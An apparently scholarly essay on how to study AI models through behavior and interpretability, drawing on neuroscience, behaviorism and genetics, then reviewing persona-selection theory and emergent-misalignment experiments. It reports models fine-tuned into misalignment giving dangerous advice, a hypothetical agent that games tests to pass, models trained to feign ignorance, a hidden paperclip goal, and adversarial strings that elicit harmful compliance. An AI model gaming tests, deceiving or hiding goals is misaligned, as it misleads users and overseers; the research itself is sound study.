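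Their example of weakly electric fish is better evidence. These fish surround themselves with an electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. Researchers typically studied this sense by distorting the field across the whole fish. But a fish interprets such a broad distortion as a signal from another fish, whereas prey distorts the field only in one small area. Researchers did not fully understand this until they tracked fish catching prey in three dimensions and calculated what signals reached the brain during the hunt. When they applied small distortions that imitated prey, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles the two kinds of signal differently.

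In this case, watching behavior changed what physiologists found inside the brain. But the earlier researchers had not ignored behavior, since their method came from work on how two fish with the same electrical frequency shift their frequencies apart to avoid jamming each other's senses. So an experiment reveals only the mechanisms that its stimuli activate, whether it tests behavior or records from neurons.

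Research on hearing supports both approaches. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain delays the signals from the two ears by various amounts and sends them to neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. Which neuron fires indicates where the sound came from. Physiologists later found much the same arrangement in barn owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognized it without Jeffress's hypothesis. However, gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Knowing the task gave researchers a good idea of what to look for, but they had to examine the brain to find out which algorithm each animal used.

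Krakauer and colleagues also wanted experimenters to study natural behavior, meaning what an animal does to survive in its native habitat. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) replies that rodents, humans and other adaptable species may have no native habitat in this sense. He would rather measure which behaviors let animals survive and reproduce across many environments.

Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, worries instead about words such as "memory" that neuroscientists inherited from everyday psychology. They often use the same word for the thing they want to explain and for the explanation, then search the brain for a compartment that matches it, though the brain may not divide up that way. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, answer that he is too pessimistic about psychological concepts, and they reject his proposal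 to start from the brain. Buzsáki's warning is still useful to anyone who plans to look for "honesty" or "deception" in a network. But it is an argument against trusting familiar words, and researchers can measure behavior carefully without relying on them.

### A microprocessor as a test case

A method for understanding brains is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscience's methods on a computer chip whose design is known. The chip, the MOS 6502, was the processor in the Apple I, and the Atari Video Game System used an almost identical one. The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers.

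Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviors", and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. They could record every transistor and alter any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with neurons in a human brain.

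Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 others stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Those 186 perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need at that moment and the others did not, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

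They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to particular sights. Several responded strongly, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five they showed was directly involved in setting the brightness. The responses probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

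The correlations between transistors were just as unhelpful, giving no useful clue to what the transistors were computing. In a sample of 64, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But a model based on that assumption badly mispredicted how often many of them switched on together. Real neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists have often hoped to learn from it how neurons interact.

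Another analysis used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But when the chip ran *Pitfall*, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and when it ran *Donkey Kong*, the analysis wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder. A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors in a few underlying patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. But none of the analyses came close to recovering the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

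Jonas and Kording thought cleaner experiments would have helped, because a game uses many parts of the chip at once. They could have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated one arithmetic operation. They also lacked a theory of what to look for. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

Krakauer and colleagues blamed the treatment of behavior. They pointed out that ten seconds of a game with no player is hardly behavior, and that an engineer copying the machine would first work out what it has to do, such as keeping score and responding to the joystick. That would be a sensible start, but it could not reveal the whole design, because the rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, and a differently built chip could run an equivalent program. Nobody in this exchange showed that starting with behavior would have recovered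 the chip's design.

The experiment is good evidence that a complete record of the parts is not enough to understand a system, and that respectable methods can produce plausible but false findings. But it is not evidence against reduction. The simulation reproduced the games from the transistors and their connections alone, so the parts do determine the behavior. Engineers can also explain the chip from the bottom up because they have the right concepts for the levels in between. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders, and adders make up part of the arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording wrote that neuroscientists could understand a chip but "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking".

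### What behaviorism cost

Psychologists have also made the opposite mistake of studying behavior while refusing to hypothesize about the mental processes behind it. They had good reasons at first. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, psychology in the late nineteenth century relied too much on scientists' reports of their own minds, and researchers who studied animals were credulous. One described scorpions that attempted suicide. A horse named Clever Hans seemed able to add, but investigators found that he was using the questioner's face and posture to tell when to stop tapping his hoof.

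In 1913, John Watson proposed that psychologists should study only observable behavior. His approach, behaviorism, dominated the field for decades. Its most famous proponent, B. F. Skinner, tried to explain behavior entirely through an organism's surroundings and its history of reinforcement, meaning which of its actions had led to rewards such as food. He did not deny that inner states exist. In Chapter 3 of *Science and Human Behavior*, he wrote that knowing a thirsty animal will drink is no help unless we also know how to make it thirsty. Once we know that, he thought, we can leave thirst out of the explanation.

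The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* quotes Skinner's more general argument. Events outside an animal affect its nervous system, which produces its behavior. If both steps follow laws, then laws must also connect the outside events directly to the behavior, so a psychologist can leave out the nervous system. The flaw is that such laws might be too complicated for anyone to find. A few facts about what an animal remembers and wants might predict its next action just as well as an enormously long list of everything that ever happened to it. Like a constructionist, Skinner assumed that if one thing determines another, people can work out the second from the first.

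Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, showed how badly Skinner's approach worked for language. Skinner had said that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the person might instead have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low". Skinner would have to explain each remark by a different property, which he could identify only after hearing the remark, so his theory could not predict what the person would say.

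Chomsky also cited experiments on rats that had explored a maze without reward. When an experimenter later put food in the maze, these rats made far fewer errors than rats that had never explored it. They had evidently learned the layout before anyone rewarded them, but nothing in their earlier behavior had revealed it.

He proposed that speakers have an internal grammar, a system of rules that lets them recognize and understand sentences they have never heard. For example, "struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" seem to have the same form. But without "can be", we have to say that struggling artists *are* a nuisance and that marking papers *is* one. English speakers must therefore keep track of a structural difference that isn't visible in the original word order.

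Chomsky, who did not examine any neurons, wrote that without independent evidence from neurophysiology, people have to infer an organism's internal structure from its behavior and surroundings. The cognitive revolution that followed, in which psychologists turned to mental representations and processes, also began largely with behavioral evidence. So behaviorism's mistake was to restrict what its explanations could mention. A behavioral science of AI need not repeat it, since researchers can propose that a model has some internal state, predict what the model would then do, and test the prediction.

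Language models have reopened the part of the debate about whether grammar is innate, because they learn grammar from text without anyone programming its rules. This weakens the case that grammar must be innate, although the models are trained on far more words than any child hears. In 1959, Chomsky had left open how much was innate. The success of language models does not support Skinner's ban on inner states, since researchers have found inner states in them, such as OthelloGPT's representation of the board.

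The ban also delayed research on animals. *Asterisk* describes how mid-century scientists avoided explaining animal behavior through beliefs or intentions, and how skeptics accused Jane Goodall of sentimentality after she saw chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites in 1960. Scientists also thought that gibbons could not use tools, because gibbons ignored tools placed on the ground. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. A better behavioral experiment corrected the mistake. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

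### Genes before molecules

Geneticists, whose field is often the model for people who want to explain a science through its parts, inferred their main principles from external evidence long before anyone thought seriously about the gene's molecular structure. The biologist Richard Dawkins pointed this out in 1976, and Krakauer and colleagues quote him. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants, counted their offspring, and worked out that the plants inherit traits in separate units. Biochemists later knew from his results that they needed to find something that comes in discrete units and passes from parent to offspring.

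Geneticists then learned things from the reduction to biochemistry that they could not have learned by counting. The structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953, suggested how genes copy themselves. In the same decade, biochemists traced sickle-cell disease to a change in a single amino acid of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors can now test prospective parents for the gene before they have a child with the disease, whereas a family's medical history may give no warning. Although the higher-level laws came first, this is the strongest historical argument for studying parts, and it is especially relevant where people need to detect a rare danger before it appears.

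### How networks differ from brains

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a human brain, and they can rarely change just one thing at a time. Interpretability researchers, who can record and change any activation in a network, have a much easier job.

Behavioral researchers benefit just as much from better access to the system they study. They can ask thousands of copies of a language model the same question with one word changed, and every new copy starts from the same state. A person would remember the earlier question, which would affect later answers. Researchers can also train a small network many times and vary only the data or the random seed, but they can't raise the same child twice. Better access is therefore no reason to prefer one level of description to the other.

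Access doesn't guarantee understanding either. Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated chip, but their methods still failed to explain how it worked. Interpretability researchers have since improved on those methods. An interchange intervention, for example, tests a specific hypothesis about an algorithm, much as someone might search a chip for adders. But researchers still need a good hypothesis, and the false "carry" variable in Llama shows that a search can appear to confirm a bad one. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems people already understand. Researchers can do this by training a network to follow a chosen algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did.

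Networks are harder to study than animals in some ways. Evolution shaped the electric fish's senses for hunting, so biologists knew which behavior to watch. A language model has no natural habitat, and the nearest equivalent is ordinary use. A test that differs from ordinary use may engage different processes in the model, as the whole-body distortions did in the fish.

Language models are also unusually prone to the Clever Hans effect. *Asterisk* notes that developers train them to please people and to pick up on what users intend, so a questioner's expectations can affect the answer through the prompt. Experimenters may get simple answers if they expect a simple machine, or answers that sound conscious if they expect a conscious being. A test can also hide an ability. GPT-3 often failed at mathematical word problems until people added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, just as the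 gibbons failed until someone hung up the tools.

Biologists could build on decades of results about electric fish because the fish today are much like those of 1960, whereas developers often replace a language model within months.

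## How can a model's behavior be studied scientifically?

Developers usually release a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. A benchmark measures how well a model performs, but two models can get the same score by doing very different things. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine two AI agents that have to fix a bug. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as editing files or using websites.) One agent finds the underlying mistake and corrects it. The other adds code that handles only the cases in the developer's tests. Both pass every test and get full marks.

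Let π_A and π_B be the two agents' policies, meaning the ways they choose actions. Let M be the score, and let φ be a property we care about, such as whether the repair is robust. If

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B),

then the score doesn't reveal the property. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioral test as a further measurement, B, that researchers take from the agents' actions and that differs whenever φ differs. For the two debuggers, B might be the size and structure of the changes to the code. A second benchmark with hidden test cases would also expose the shortcut, so the two kinds of test can look much alike. But someone has to suspect the shortcut before they can write either one.

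Benchmarks are also a poor way to discover unexpected behavior. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) gives the example of GPT-2, which would summarize an article if someone typed "TL;DR" after it. People found this by looking at what the model wrote, and only afterwards measured how well it summarized.

### From machine behavior to behavioral tests

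In 2019, researchers from several disciplines proposed a field called "machine behavior". Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the field would study intelligent machines as actors with their own patterns of behavior, much as biologists study animals in their environments. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Machine Psychology* to test language models with experiments modeled on those psychologists use with people.

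Some alignment researchers prefer the name "LLM psychology" (LLM stands for "large language model"). They want to combine experiments with field work, in which a researcher talks with a model at length and looks for surprises. A researcher who sees something odd can return to that point in the conversation and change one detail.

Later proposals focus more on a model's surroundings. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's behavior depends on its memory, its tools and the other agents it deals with, as well as on the model inside it. They want researchers to observe agents, intervene to test hypotheses, and use theory to interpret the results.

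*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a separate agenda, borrows the idea of revealed preference from economics. Researchers might ask a model to divide sums of money between itself and a partner, then estimate whether its choices best fit maximizing its own payoff, the partner's, or a mixture of the two. The result is an "as-if" objective. It doesn't explain how the model reaches its decisions, but it is short, and researchers can test its predictions in other situations.

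These proposals are research programs, so they are not themselves evidence that models have stable regularities. Most of them also describe behavioral research as a complement to interpretability.

### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue for starting with behavior. Suppose a company releases a model called the Newformer, which beats existing models on most benchmarks. It isn't a transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every other well-known language model. It has no attention mechanism, and some of its components are not differentiable, so researchers can't use gradient descent on them in the usual way. Nobody can afford to train another copy, and smaller versions don't behave like the original.

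Much of what researchers know about attention heads would not apply to the Newformer, and its benchmark scores would show only that it was better. But they could immediately check whether it shares particular behaviors with older models, such as repeating phrases more often than its training text does or making more mistakes when words are misspelled.

Researchers had learned to visualize the "gates" that control memory in recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes text one step at a time. The transformers that replaced these networks have no such gates, so this method can't be used on them, but tests with misspelled words work on any model that reads text.

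Behavior can also show interpretability researchers what to look for. Researchers first noticed that transformers copy words from earlier in a text, which helps a model summarize an article full of unfamiliar names. Others then found attention heads that do the copying. This led them to "induction heads", which also continue more abstract patterns.

The thought experiment is a good reason not to rely only on methods that depend on one design, but it is less of a problem for more general methods. For example, researchers could try an interchange intervention on the Newformer, since it requires only internal states to swap. Distributed Alignment Search might fail without gradients.

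Behavioral categories could become obsolete too. Holtzman and colleagues think this is very unlikely as long as developers train models to imitate things that people understand. Their argument is convincing for behavior that models learn by imitation, but weaker for behavior they learn by being rewarded for success at a task, since the most successful behavior need not resemble anything human.

### How many bits does a rule save?

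Holtzman and colleagues define a behavior as a function from a model's inputs to features of its outputs. The model itself is a function

M: X × R → Y,

where X is the set of possible inputs, R is a source of randomness and Y is the set of possible outputs. A behavior is a simpler function

B: X → F,

where F is a set of features. For a model that draws pictures, B might give the probability that the picture for a particular prompt contains a dog. For a language model, B might predict whether the answer will get stuck repeating itself.

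A behavior explains a model to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the output. The reduction is the mutual information between them:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B),

where H is again uncertainty in bits, and H(M | B) is what remains once we know what B predicts.

This measure has an obvious loophole. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a copy of the model is a perfect "behavior" that explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also count the length of the rule. The best behavior is the one that minimizes

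(bits needed to state B) + α × H(M | B),

where α sets how much the remaining uncertainty matters.

Suppose, for example, that researchers send a model 1,000 requests, half of them dangerous, and record only whether it refuses. It refuses 500 of them, so without any rule there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each answer. One possible rule is that the model refuses dangerous requests and accepts harmless ones. If this is right for 90% of each group, the remaining uncertainty per answer is

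−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the rule saves 0.53 bits. A rival rule is that the model refuses requests with alarming words in them, such as "bomb" or "kill". Suppose half the requests contain such a word, and this rule is right for 95% of each group. It leaves only 0.29 bits. If each rule takes 200 bits to state and α is 1,000, the number of answers, the totals are as follows.

| Rule | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
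|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refuses dangerous requests | 200 | 469 | 669 |
| Refuses alarming words | 200 | 286 | 486 |
| List of all 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The rule about alarming words is a better description than the complete list, which leaves no uncertainty but is as long as the data and predicts nothing about the next request. Any uncertainty a rule leaves comes from the model's random choice of tokens or from details of the request that the rule ignores. If it all comes from the random choice of tokens, the rule screens off those details, meaning that knowing them would not improve the prediction.

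The ranking depends on which requests the researchers chose. With these numbers, at least 425 of the 500 dangerous requests must contain an alarming word, so the two rules usually make the same prediction. On a different set of requests, the first rule might win. Holtzman and colleagues accept this and suggest measuring a behavior on the inputs that matter to the researcher. The other extreme is to give equal weight to every possible input. Most of these are gibberish, and a rule that worked on them would be closer to a complete reverse-engineering of the model.

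The length of a rule is also somewhat arbitrary. "Dangerous" is a short word, but recognizing danger takes a lot of knowledge that the 200 bits don't include.

### Exploring with prompts and testing with prompts

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes prompt science from prompt engineering. Prompt engineering uses trial and error to find the best prompt for a particular model and task, without trying to understand why it works. Prompt science uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in a model's outputs, and its claims must be falsifiable. It includes exploratory prompting, which looks for new behavior, and prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to test a hypothesis.

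In 2023, researchers exploring an early version of GPT-4 reported many new abilities, such as writing stories with hidden messages. Others then tested some of its abilities more carefully. One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of three, for example, turns A into D. GPT-4 could decode such messages but had trouble encoding them. It also did much worse with shifts other than 1, 3 and 13, which are the ones commonly used online. A single successful demonstration would have suggested that GPT-4 understood the cipher in general.

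Critics object that tiny changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity makes prompt engineering harder but prompt science more powerful, because researchers can use it to learn what influences the model. That is right if researchers vary the wording deliberately and report the results. If they test only one wording, they can't tell whether a result holds for the model generally or only for that wording.

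Another objection is that researchers can keep changing the prompt until they get the result they want. Holtzman and Tan answer that a model does nothing without a prompt, so a better result from a better prompt shows a real ability of the model and prompt together. This is a good answer for studies of what a model can do, but it doesn't help with studies of what a model tends to do. If one prompt in a thousand gets a model to lie, the model can lie, but researchers still have to find out how often it lies in ordinary use.

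### Belief or acceptance?

Researchers may also need to vary the situation to work out what a model's internal states represent. They have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the sentence it is processing is true or false. Some philosophers would count the states a probe detects as beliefs if they are generally accurate, are coherent with one another, occur across many topics and help guide what the model writes.

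In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that another state, called acceptance, could meet the same conditions. To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some purpose, with or without believing it. For example, a defense lawyer may build a case on a client's innocence while doubting it. A language model might likewise accept a user's assumption only because the conversation calls for it.

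Beliefs respond to evidence and mostly stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on the practical stakes. A probe trained on isolated sentences labeled "true" and "false" can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because neither the evidence nor the stakes vary.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary four parts of a model's situation: its weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier conversation it can access. Suppose a model says a bridge is safe. Researchers could ask again during a role-play, have the model plan a truck's route and see whether the route crosses the bridge, or add a worrying inspection report to the conversation. If the role-play changes the answer but the report doesn't, "accepts" is probably a better description than "believes".

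Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues that used this approach. The researchers asked models for their views on various questions and had them act on their answers. For example, they asked models whether to ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the issue, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices shifted too. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

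The objection is mainly to the narrow data that researchers use with probes. Researchers could run a probe while varying the stakes and the evidence, though designing the data would take work. Narrow behavioral evidence has the same weakness, since a model that says it believes something may only be accepting it.

### Designing an experiment

Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The original 1,000 requests were not a severe test of either rule about refusals, because danger and alarming words usually appeared together. A better experiment would vary the two separately.

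| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Both rules predict refusal | Only the danger rule predicts refusal |
| **Harmless** | Only the word rule predicts refusal | Neither rule predicts refusal |

Requests that sound more or less dangerous than they are can show which rule is wrong. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless but contains the alarming word "kill", while a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia is dangerous but contains no alarming words.

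The groups should otherwise be as similar as possible, for example in length and politeness. This is hard because a model may infer more from a change than the researcher intended. *AI Behavioral Science* describes a study in which researchers meant to change only one product's price, but telling the model that this price was high also led it to infer that competitors' prices were high. One remedy is to ask the model, under each version of the prompt, about the things that should have stayed the same.

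Cherep and colleagues describe a more direct kind of control for agents that shop online. Software sits between the agent and a real website and changes one detail of the page, such as the price or the rating. Any consistent difference in what the agent buys must come from that detail. The agents were far more sensitive than people to every detail the researchers changed.

Because a model chooses tokens partly at random, one answer is only one draw from a distribution. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends that researchers report, at a minimum, how many answers they collected, how the answers were distributed, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. They should also repeat the experiment with many paraphrases of the prompt and report how much the result varies. If a model refuses 80% of the time with one wording and 30% with another, the average of 55%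 does not describe its behavior with either wording.

Research on politeness, which van Duijn and colleagues review, shows why a general conclusion about language models shouldn't rest on a single study. One study in three languages found that rude prompts tended to make several models perform worse. Another found that rude prompts slightly improved GPT-4o's answers to multiple-choice questions.

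Researchers should test several models. They also need to record exactly which version of each they used and when, because a company can change or withdraw a model without notice. *AI Behavioral Science* suggests rerunning the same tests over time to detect such changes, and repeating important experiments on models with downloadable weights, because a downloaded copy doesn't change.

Preregistration means writing down the hypothesis, prompts, scoring rules and number of trials before collecting any data. It is especially useful for studying models because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. Suppose a researcher tests 20 wordings that have no real effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to work. The chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A preregistered plan lets readers see that the researcher tried 20 wordings and not just the successful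 one.

The last step is to test the rule in situations that weren't used to find it. Requests in another language, or requests that reach an agent through a document it opens, would be a stronger test than more paraphrases of the same requests. For alignment research, the test situations should resemble those in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### When the test comes from human psychology

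A test that works on people may measure something else in a model. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example from a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. People typically take turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but it chose its own favorite in every round. A questionnaire about the other player's behavior would therefore have been a poor measure of GPT-4's ability to cooperate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between the traits that models claim to have and how they behave. Researchers can address this problem by checking that a test score predicts what the model does in other tasks before giving the score a psychological name.

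Tests designed for humans may also appear in a model's training data, along with the answers. A famous one is about a boy called Maxi, who leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. Children have to say where Maxi will look for it, which requires them to keep track of a belief they know to be false. GPT-3.5 and later models passed tests of this kind but often failed after small changes, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors so that Maxi can see where the chocolate is.

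To avoid this contamination, researchers have written new tests. ToMBench has 2,860 questions written from scratch, and ExploreToM uses a program to search for stories that are difficult for models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored only slightly above chance on ExploreToM's stories. Published tests can also end up in training data, so researchers have to keep some questions private or continue writing new ones.

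Anthropomorphism, or treating nonhuman things as human, can lead a researcher to explain a model's answer by a belief or a wish when something simpler would do. The remedy is to state the finding without the psychological word, as Friedman and Duede do with the plastics experiment, and to test the simpler explanation as a rival. The word is worth keeping if it leads to correct predictions that the simpler explanation misses.

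The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it fails a test that doesn't suit it, as happened with the gibbons and their tools. Base models, which have had only pretraining, are at a similar disadvantage when researchers ask them questions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a fairer test: giving the model Maxi's story and comparing the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

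## Do psychological descriptions predict how models behave in new situations?

If words such as "honest" and "malicious" describe stable patterns in a model's behavior, they should predict what the model does in new situations. The most developed theory that uses such words treats an AI assistant as a character that a language model plays.

### The persona selection model

A model that continues a novel, a speech or a forum argument has to predict what a particular person would write next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, reason that pretraining therefore teaches models to simulate a huge range of characters. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. They credit the idea to others, some of whom published it in 2022.

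According to the theory, training a model to give answer *y* to prompt *x* should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, even on unrelated topics. In one experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. In another, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The training data included no examples of Pangolin's answers, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

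Marks and colleagues also point to human-like behavior that developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from training, because any system that imitates human writing will produce phrases like "our ancestors", whether or not it has anything like a character.

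Some model behavior doesn't look human at all. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its reasoning but answered no, then corrected itself. Researchers have also used automated search to find near-gibberish strings that get models to comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such behavior to the limits of the underlying network. Similarly, a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may mistakenly give a well-informed character a false belief. This explanation may well be right, but a theory that can attribute any odd behavior to a poor portrayal of the character is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which mistakes count.

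It is an open question how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant to hide them. At the other, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to use. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character is lying, so studying the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

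In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote in the user's role. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in a user's voice that promised a probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 such messages, the pretrained version of the model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues think several of the competing views could explain this.

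### Insecure code and bad advice

The theory's best-known evidence is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The resulting model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

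Betley's team found no such effect in two controls: training on secure code, and training on the same insecure code when the users said they needed it for teaching. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered ones. The preregistered figure is the better guide to how broad the change was.

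In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four model families. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

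Training on insecure code did the most damage in every model family. The two Qwen models also got worse after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from the fine-tuning itself.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". The researchers got similar results by rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so the model had no malicious examples to copy.

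Some models seem to resist becoming misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on insecure code produced no misaligned answers. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The original experiment found the opposite order, with more misaligned answers after insecure code, and that difference was its strongest evidence for an explanation in terms of character.

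### Was it a prediction?

The persona rule implies that training the Assistant to slip security flaws into a stranger's program should make it more malicious, because a person who does that is probably malicious. But Marks and colleagues published their theory the year after this result was discovered, so the result is one of the observations the theory had to fit. They list it among several "surprising" results that the theory accounts for, and Wang and colleagues also call it surprising.

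The theory could also have fitted the opposite result. If the model had behaved well on every other subject, we could have said it had learned to play a careless but otherwise decent programmer. Applying the rule requires someone to judge which character best matches the training data, and that judgment is easier after seeing the outcome.

The educational control leaves less room for this. The code is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the apparent intention of the person writing it. Developers use this effect in a technique called inoculation prompting. If a training set contains bad behavior, they add an instruction that asks for it, so that producing it is no longer a sign of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

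A rival explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that fine-tuning may change whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts may also affect other behavior. Nadaf tested this by looking for the relevant structure before any harmful training. He had the unmodified Qwen model read the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as the words of a careful one, and extracted the directions in which the activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

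This is good evidence that the model already had a representation of reckless speakers that could produce broad misbehavior. It is less clear that fine-tuning normally works through that representation, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior. The intervention may have prevented the broad misalignment just by preventing that learning.

### Traits as directions in a network

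Several other groups have found directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits, which lets researchers connect two levels of description. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after they trained the model on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. In some cases the feature became more active before the researchers' behavioral tests detected any misalignment.

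*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on four models with downloadable weights. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

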